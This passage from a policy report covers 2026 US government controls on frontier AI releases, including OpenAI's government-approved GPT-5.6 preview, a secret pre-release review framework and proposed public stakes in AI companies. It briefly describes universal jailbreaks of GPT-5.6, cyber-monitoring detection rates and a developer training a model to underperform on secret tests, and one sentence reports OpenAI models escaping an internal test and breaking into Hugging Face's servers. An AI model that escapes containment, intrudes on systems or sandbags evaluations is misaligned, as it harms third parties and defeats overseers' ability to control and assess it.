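On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged Lutnick's order in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is a startup in San Jose, California, that builds AI tools for lawyers. According to TechSpot, it said that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

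Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials. One difficulty with that argument is that the protection for such materials belongs to sanctions law, and Lutnick had relied on export law.

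The government could also dispute who caused the harm, because Anthropic decided to cut off American customers. But Legion has employees in Canada, and the order did cover them, so part of its complaint does not depend on Anthropic's decision.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported by early December. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Judges sometimes hear such cases anyway if an agency could easily do the same thing again, and BIS has given no sign that it thinks it lacked the power to impose the controls.

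### The House letter and Kessler's testimony

Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, all members of the House of Representatives, had raised many of these legal doubts on 18 June in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked twelve questions and requested a reply by 26 June.

The representatives asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process in section 4817 and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. They asked what evidence showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and who had tested the models. They also asked whether other models, including some that anyone can download, had the same abilities, and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

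Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter.

Kessler's answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which does not mention approval by other departments. It does not address section 4817, which requires an interagency process to identify the technology first. Officials from several agencies had discussed Fable in a day of urgent meetings on 12 June, but without the public comment that such a process involves. Kessler's testimony therefore leaves the order depending mainly on the military-intelligence rule, which is poorly suited to a worldwide ban.

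Kessler also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers had judged Fable 5's safeguards to be strong.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the path in Executive Order 14409, and that companies now know this. Critics of that voluntary scheme had only been able to infer that refusing might bring trouble from another agency, but Kessler told Congress so openly. The threat could work even if the legal theory behind it would fail in court, because an "is informed" letter takes effect at once and a lawsuit can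 take months.

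## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and customer-by-customer approval

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved customers because officials had asked it to limit the release. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July. Gizmodo was referring to this case when it wrote that Anthropic "isn't the only target". OpenAI never received an export order, and officials cited no legal authority for their request. People still disagree about whether OpenAI could have refused.

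### Sol, Terra and Luna

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs half as much, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which customers could already use.

OpenAI called Sol its strongest model yet for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities, it rated all three models "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical". A Critical model could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and built parts of an attack but never a complete one.

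The company also added new safeguards, with classifiers that monitor activity inside Sol and Terra while the models write an answer. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether the content is harmful.

### The talks and the request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, including at chief executive Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve customers one by one or to limit the first group to around 20.

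The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. However, the White House had reportedly already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview that spring.

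OpenAI told officials about its planned staggered release in the week of 22 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then called Altman on Wednesday 24 June and advised against even that limited launch until other agencies had signed off, Wright reported. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices had asked for a limited preview, but Lutnick evidently did not think their agreement was enough. The framework that might have settled whose approval was required was not due until August.

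Altman told employees about the preview at a question-and-answer session that Wednesday and in a memo the next day. He wrote in the memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information, which broke the story. He added that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

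### How approval worked

OpenAI proposed the customers and the government approved them. OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Approved customers could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or build them into their own software, but the models were not available in ChatGPT. OpenAI expected to add more customers the following week.

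The public announcement made the government's role sound smaller than Altman's memo did. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials just received a list. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own staff, and OpenAI also told Roytburg and Nolan that the government had approved the first users.

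The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* noted that OpenAI had not published the terms of the arrangement and that most of the details came from Altman and unnamed sources. OpenAI also did not name the approved customers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. A hospital software company that wanted to use Sol to check its code, for example, would have had to persuade OpenAI to put its name forward without knowing what officials were looking for, and could not have appealed if they turned it down.

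OpenAI accepted these terms but objected to them publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. The company called the preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It said it would meanwhile work with the administration on the framework required by Executive Order 14409 and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

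### The general release

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced that night that it would release all three models to the public on Thursday 9 July. The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as Altman had hoped.

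A White House official objected to the words "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is fair as a statement of law, since the executive order gives no one the power to license models, but it poorly describes what happened. Altman had told his staff that the government was approving individual customers, and a week earlier Lutnick had written about approving Fable 5.

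### Whether the review changed the models

OpenAI published a safety report, or system card, when the preview began and an updated one at the general release. Comparing the two gives the best public evidence of what changed in between.

The July version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept the same ratings and added that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of the company's previous models. Because the comparison is with earlier models, not with Sol as it was in June, it does not show that the review strengthened the safeguards. Users whose harmless requests get blocked can retry them on a less capable model. OpenAI presented the caution as its own practice of starting conservatively and adjusting later.

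Detection did not improve much, if at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 81.6% of deliberately difficult examples of high-risk cyber activity. The July version reports 80.6%.

Two smaller additions, both concerning OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, look more like changes officials might have wanted. The programme gives verified security professionals a less restricted service. In July OpenAI wrote that it was doing more to keep out risky organisations and users in risky countries, and that individual members would need stronger account security to keep using its most capable models for cyber work. Its June description of the programme mentioned neither measure. Officials had recently worried about Chinese access to Mythos, so they may well have asked for these measures, but OpenAI may already have planned them.

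The July card also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This result is hard to reconcile with a consistent standard, because the U.S. government forced Fable 5 offline over a much narrower bypass, even though outside testers had found no universal jailbreak before its release.

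The comparison is inexact because the institute's testers could read the monitoring system's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, which a real attacker could not. Still, if officials were judging both models by the strength of their safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable 5 did worse. The public evidence suggests that the review mainly affected who could use GPT-5.6 for two weeks and probably had little effect on the models themselves.

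### Testing the "Mythos-like" explanation

The official reason for the request comes from one unnamed source, who told Axios that the government had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The source denied that the administration had become more interventionist, and said that any model this strong now gets the same treatment because officials want to be sure that the companies have adequate safeguards.

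Test results support the comparison for Sol. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get toward turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on this test while producing about a third as much text. In the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April and two for GPT-5.5. Roytburg and Nolan judged Sol slightly weaker than the newer Mythos 5.

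Other tests showed a smaller advance. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, tested whether Sol and GPT-5.5 could find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Irregular judged Sol to be as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking or slightly better, though GPT-5.5 found the most severe flaws.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with tighter controls on cyber requests, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported, and the government did not ask OpenAI to hold it back. GPT-5.5 may have fallen just short of the level that worried officials, or they may not have had a policy yet, since Anthropic had announced Mythos only about two weeks earlier. Nobody outside the government could tell which, because it had not published a threshold.

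The restrictions on Terra and Luna are the hardest to explain by "Mythos-like" ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* noted that, by OpenAI's account, neither model advanced the frontier. Luna even did worse on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so "Mythos-like" ability cannot be the reason for holding Luna back. The preview still restricted all three models. OpenAI may have preferred to launch them together, or officials may have asked about "GPT-5.6" without distinguishing between its versions.

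### Whether OpenAI could have refused

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline for twelve days on Lutnick's order when he called Altman. The Information described a "new normal" for AI companies after that confrontation. Washenko (2026) used the subheading "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

Altman's explanation to employees supports this view. He said the preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, which only makes sense if he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay or something worse. OpenAI also hadn't expected such strict terms, and it complained about them in its launch announcement.

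There is evidence on the other side, though. OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before Lutnick acted against Anthropic, and it had supported the executive order. It had previously limited another model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security teams. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The Next Web pointed out that government involvement gives a company some political cover if something goes wrong.

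OpenAI would probably have released Sol in stages anyway, but it would have been much less likely to let officials approve customers one by one if Anthropic's models had still been online. Officials made the request because of Sol's abilities. No public account describes an explicit threat, but Altman hardly needed one after the order against Anthropic, which is why OpenAI accepted terms it disliked.

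Critics focused on the lack of rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the government's actions a "power grab". Ball's description fits this case well, because the government had testers, a list of names and, in practice, the power of approval, but no published criteria.

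### A request instead of an order

OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a binding order, with penalties for disobeying, three days after it had released its models. The timing made OpenAI's case less disruptive, because the public did not lose a product it had begun to rely on. Some early testers may have lost access, however. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote of the time "when we lost access to 5.6", in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

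The request to OpenAI went further than the order to Anthropic in one respect. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic formally restricted only foreigners, while the OpenAI preview excluded almost everyone, regardless of nationality. On the day the preview began, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, about five times as many as could use Sol.

A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the Anthropic order because a letter cited particular laws. A company left off OpenAI's list had no such document, and the government could answer that OpenAI had chosen its own customers. OpenAI would also have struggled to sue over something it had agreed to do.

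### The delayed share listing

On 25 June, the day the request became public, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering postponing its stock market listing until 2027. Wright suspected that the industry's relationship with an unpredictable government was contributing to OpenAI's hesitation. Semafor more cautiously described the timing as "perhaps coincidentally" close.

OpenAI's executives reportedly put off the listing because they were uneasy about choppy markets and the volatile debut of SpaceX, which had gone public on 12 June. The timing is the only public evidence that the GPT-5.6 request influenced the decision, and a preview of about two weeks would not by itself justify a delay until the following year. Investors might still reasonably worry that officials could delay any future model, and WCCB Charlotte called government oversight "another complication" for both OpenAI's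 and Anthropic's plans to go public.

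## The unpublished review framework and the choice of who gets access

On 17 July, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, CNBC reported that the White House would decide which organisations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials were then finishing the review framework that Executive Order 14409 required. The framework could have settled publicly how such decisions were made, but officials kept it secret after completing it on time.

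### Gold Eagle and the July access decisions

CNBC's story was about a new programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, summarised its main claim as being that Anthropic now needed government approval for its list of Project Glasswing partners, and that OpenAI needed it for Daybreak, a similar consortium. Quartz (2026) described a central government body that could decide which partners joined each new launch. Constantin counted two anonymous sources behind the story, while Quartz mentioned one. Quartz also wrote that Fable 5 was still restricted, although Lutnick had lifted the controls on 30 June, so its other details may be unreliable too.

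The White House describes Gold Eagle much more narrowly. It launched the programme on 14 July as the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order had called for. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, quotes a press release in its *Complaint* (2026) that calls the programme a "new operational model for cyber defense". A senior official told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that government and industry engineers would work on the flaws together, using models such as Mythos to help find them. None of this requires officials to choose an AI company's customers.

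The White House did not say who had joined Gold Eagle, on what terms, or under what legal authority it operated. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy points out that this law does not authorise the government to run a clearinghouse.

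There is good evidence that officials had already chosen who could use Mythos 5 in late June and GPT-5.6 during its preview. Only CNBC's unnamed sources support the claim that this had become a standing rule for every launch, run through Gold Eagle.

A White House official denied the claim in the same words the White House had used about GPT-5.6, so the denial carries limited weight. CNBC's report is therefore a plausible account of what the companies were experiencing, but it is much less certain that a formal rule existed.

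### Finishing the framework

Officials had been negotiating with the companies since at least early July. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to advanced models. An announcement was possible within a week but took a month.

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The official would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. A government index of withheld records supports the claim about timing, since it lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White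 House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

The White House went over the framework with companies on Tuesday 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies". But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. There may have been more than one session, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to "meetings" that day. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the text.

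Reports conflict over whether the largest companies had seen the framework before the meeting. Axios reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Semafor reported the next day that those three companies and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework". Both reports could be right if the three companies had commented on a draft but not received the final version. If Axios is right, the three companies had a chance to influence rules that would apply to them and their competitors. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but did not name them.

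It is also unclear how final the framework was. Forlini's sources described a review of the "current draft", and people at the meeting suggested another event. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had hoped for "defined criteria, timelines" and a quick route to release. Two people told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that some in the industry came away feeling that officials had given them little guidance. Others thought that was natural for a framework meant to change with the technology. Nolan nevertheless reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

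### What is known about its contents

Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources familiar with the August meetings. Axios published the fullest account. The table combines it with other reports and the executive order's provisions.

| Subject | Known or reported | Still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define either term |
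| Threshold | Classified, though officials may share it with developers and researchers | Where it lies and who knows it |
| Open models | Exempt for now | Whether a company could submit one anyway |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | Whether repairs or extra tests could extend it |
| Version submitted | As close as possible to the public release | What happens if the company later changes the model |
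| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who makes the final decision |
| Trusted partners | Companies and the government choose them together, under the order | Their names, the criteria and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Appeal | None reported, and the order does not provide one | Whether a company can contest a decision |

The order's definition of a covered model counts only cyber abilities, but the reported definition refers to "national security risks", which could also include help with biological weapons. SiliconANGLE reported that the framework would apply only to models with the most advanced hacking capabilities. A company whose model was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could not tell from these reports whether officials would want to see it.

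Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because a company may still be changing an early version's abilities and safeguards. But it leaves the company little time to fix any serious problems before the launch.

Axios reported that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". It did not say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a significant restriction because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. Axios may instead have meant government employees. The order requires protections against insider leaks while the government has a model, and limiting how many officials can use it would be an obvious safeguard.

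### The exemption for open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model on their own computers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that, according to three people familiar with the policy, the framework would not apply to such models. Axios reported that the text explicitly rules out using the framework to restrict open models after their release. Officials told the companies on 4 August that they might include open models later, according to the Daily Signal.

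One practical reason for the exemption is that many leading open models come from China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the American government, and the leading Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer.

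This does not explain the exemption for American open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, but the gap was already narrowing in July. Quartz reported that Kimi K3 was close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and had beaten both on at least one independent benchmark. If an open model became that dangerous, the case for reviewing it before release would be stronger than for a closed one, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 within hours.

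Nvidia, which makes AI chips and is a leading American developer of open models, may have influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the August meeting, but neither Axios nor the Daily Signal reported that he had asked for the exemption.

### Reasons for secrecy

Secrecy makes the most sense for the tests. Publishing the tasks would reveal what the NSA knows about hacking and make the tests less useful. A model trained on the tasks and their solutions could score well from memory, and officials would overestimate its abilities.

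A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could also cheat in the other direction, by training a model to do badly on those tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. This is a smaller danger in a voluntary scheme, because a company that wants to avoid review can decline to take part. It would matter more if a company wanted to tell customers its model had passed.

Companies have their own reasons to want confidentiality, since an unreleased model is a trade secret and its launch date can be valuable to competitors and investors. The government could protect both by withholding details of individual reviews while still publishing the rules that apply to all of them.

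The Daily Signal reported two defences of the White House's decision: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The second is weak, because agencies regularly publish drafts for comment, and officials could have dated the text and replaced it when they revised it. Companies also have more need to see rules that change often, since they can't rely on what someone told them at a meeting in August.

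### Smaller labs, allies and researchers

Suppose a startup is about to release a closed model that writes excellent code. It was not invited to the White House meeting, so it does not know what "state-of-the-art" means, what it would have to hand over or how officials would protect the model. Asking for a review may delay the release by a month unnecessarily, but if the startup does not ask, officials may later decide that the model is dangerous. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that the government had "tools" for developers who ignored the voluntary process. Semafor predicted this "complicated choice" before the meeting.

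Many companies with less advanced models will probably never face that choice because the framework seems unlikely to cover them. They object mainly on competitive grounds. Some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, even though the framework involves no formal approval. A bank choosing software, for example, could easily treat a federal review as a sign of quality. But Nolan notes that companies outside the framework face fewer regulatory obstacles, which could help them catch up with the leaders. It is too early to tell which effect is larger, since that depends on whether buyers care about the review.

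In a 9 September letter issued by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The groups warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture. They also argued that Congress needed the text to write its own AI laws. Senators had already raised the question of access to models in an August letter.

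Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. That description may be premature for the framework alone, which no company has to join, but it better fits the combination of secret criteria, the export order and the approval of GPT-5.6's customers.

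Allied governments also lacked information. Axios could not determine whether any would qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond, although its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. If the framework excludes allies, their banks and hospitals may have to wait for a public release before they can use a new model to look for flaws in their systems.

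In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed reports on the incident. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government's reviews test for the same behaviour. They might duplicate the government's work or miss a danger they wrongly assume it is checking for.

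In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had also limited the work of CAISI, the federal testing body, which had been sharing information with the public about models' abilities.

### What must be classified

The executive order classifies the benchmarking process for cyber capabilities, and Axios reports that the threshold is also classified. The order does not classify the framework. On 3 August the White House official seemed to accept this distinction, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

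Most critics do not ask for the classified material. Protect Democracy says its request excludes the benchmarks and thresholds, and the 28 groups accept that the government may have to withhold some parts. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

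Chilson's distinction is sound. The test tasks, a model's detailed results and any unfixed flaws the model has found should stay secret because an attacker could use them. Officials can also reasonably withhold the exact threshold, although developers near it need to know it. But an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the programme's legal basis, or from a document explaining how to request a review, how long it lasts, which agencies take part and how a company can object to the result.

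The case for publishing the names of trusted partners is less clear, because doing so could draw attackers to the organisations with access to the most powerful models. However, Anthropic itself named eleven Project Glasswing partners in April, so at least one developer considered that risk acceptable for some partners. The government could withhold the names and still publish the criteria for choosing partners, which would give excluded companies some way of telling whether officials had treated them fairly.

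### Reviews since August

The government was reviewing unreleased models before it had finished the framework, which Semafor expected to resemble those reviews. Google, for instance, said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. That review came before the framework was complete, so it cannot show how the framework works.

Protect Democracy alleged on 1 September that new frontier models were "moving through the secret review process now". It did not name the models or say how long the reviews took. Its complaint relies on "information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party thinks is true but cannot yet prove. OpenAI released its Astra model at about this time. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the release had increased the pressure to publish the framework,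 but did not say whether officials had reviewed the model first.

GPT-5.6's 13-day preview is the best available guide to how long a review would take, but it is imperfect because officials had already known the model for about a month and approved customers were using it during the tests. Under the executive order, a review would come before any trusted partner received the model, and it could be longer or shorter than 13 days.

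A model's release date cannot show whether its developer took part. A model released in September might have gone through the full 30-day review, had a shorter review under an older agreement with CAISI, or had no review because its developer declined. Outsiders depend on the company or the government to tell them which.

### The attempt to obtain the text

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) within days of the August meeting. Hammond called such final agency decisions "textbook public records". Protect Democracy filed its own request on 7 August and sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and three other agencies on 1 September (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064).

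On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle;
- the documents identifying the trusted partners;
- the legal authority for both programmes.

ONCD answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the two sides. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the withheld records is a draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing.

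The government withheld the seven-page framework under three FOIA exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 mainly covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the White House official's description of the framework in August as unclassified. Either officials classified it later, or the description was wrong about at least part of the text. The document might, for example, include the classified threshold. If so, the government could normally black out the threshold and release the rest, but ONCD said it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

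Exemption 5 can protect a draft, but generally not the final rules that an agency applies to outsiders, and the White House had said the framework was complete. The government would have a better argument if the text was still the "current draft" that Forlini's sources described, though it would then have to explain what it had finished by 1 August. A judge can inspect the pages privately to decide whether the exemptions apply. The government had not released any of the framework when Bot Mutiny reported on the index on 6 November.

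## The proposal for a public stake in AI companies

In June 2026, while officials were working out how to review AI models, Trump suggested that the American public should own part of the companies that make them. He did not publish a plan. By early December no AI company was known to have given or sold the federal government any shares, and Congress had not passed a law to take them.

### What Trump said

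Trump raised the idea with reporters aboard Air Force One on Friday 5 June, three days after signing Executive Order 14409. Several AI companies were about to list on the stock market, and he said there was so much money involved that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He thought Americans would like AI better if they profited from it, and that a stake would "make 'em rich". He promised only to look into the idea.

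Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples of the companies concerned. Trump did not name any company in the remarks quoted from the flight, and the three companies' dealings with the White House had differed. *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the NOTUS article that broke the story the day before Trump spoke, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and had discussed it again with senior officials in the preceding weeks. A source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

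That probably explains why some companies were surprised. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* cites four people who said leading firms had not expected Trump to claim that he was talking to the major AI companies about a partnership. NOTUS reported talks with more than one company but named only one executive as taking part, Altman. Trump also said that AI executives would soon visit the White House to discuss the idea. A week later the administration was in an emergency dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

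### How the government could get shares

The simplest method is for the government to buy shares. AI companies need huge sums for data centres, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in June that it would increase its share offerings to $84.75 billion, according to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026). Buying shares would put taxpayers' money at risk, and the government would normally get the same rights as other buyers of those shares. A holding of a few per cent would give it little say in how the company was run.

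The government could instead ask for shares in return for a grant, a loan or a loan guarantee. Its control would depend on the terms, and a company that badly needed the money might have to accept a government representative on its board. OpenAI had discussed federal guarantees for chip plants, but Altman said in November 2025 that it had not sought them for data centres.

Trump's officials were mainly discussing a third method, in which companies would donate the shares. Fortune (2026) reported that industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%. The shares would go into a "Public Wealth Fund", which OpenAI had proposed in an April policy paper. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the fund would invest in both AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Its influence over the companies would depend on whether the donated shares had voting rights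 and who exercised them. OpenAI's paper left policymakers and companies to work out how to finance the fund.

Congress could also require companies to pay a tax in shares. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Reuters that this would not have to give the government a controlling stake. Anthropic was exploring a "digital dividend", in which the government would tax the AI sector in the ordinary way and pay the money out to Americans, without giving them ownership of the companies or a vote in them.

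### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. Under the terms Intel announced, the government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, at $20.47 each. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from an award for making secure chips for the military. Intel had originally expected to receive this money without giving up any shares.

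The government got very little control over Intel. It took no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it could use only if Intel's ownership of its contract manufacturing business fell below 51%. The warrant therefore made it costly for Intel to sell off the factories that the grants were meant to support.

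By early July 2026, Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% since the deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which would make the government's holding worth more than $40 billion. Other chip companies' shares had also risen, so the gain is not evidence that government ownership helped Intel, but it helps explain Trump's enthusiasm. On the day he suggested a stake in AI companies, he pointed to the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). By then his administration had invested directly in at least ten companies.

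But the Intel deal is a poor model for one with OpenAI or Anthropic. The government had billions of dollars in unpaid grants to offer Intel and a law that authorized them, but it had nothing similar to offer the AI companies. Axios judged that a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress, and NOTUS's sources thought that even a voluntary transfer might face legal obstacles.

### Sanders's proposal for half the shares

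Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a far larger public stake. He outlined his plan on 1 June, four days before Trump's remarks, and introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from the rest, so that the public received half of the AI business.

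Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would receive more than $1,000 annually. The office adds that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The public's half would lose value along with the other shareholders' half, and the annual payments would shrink.

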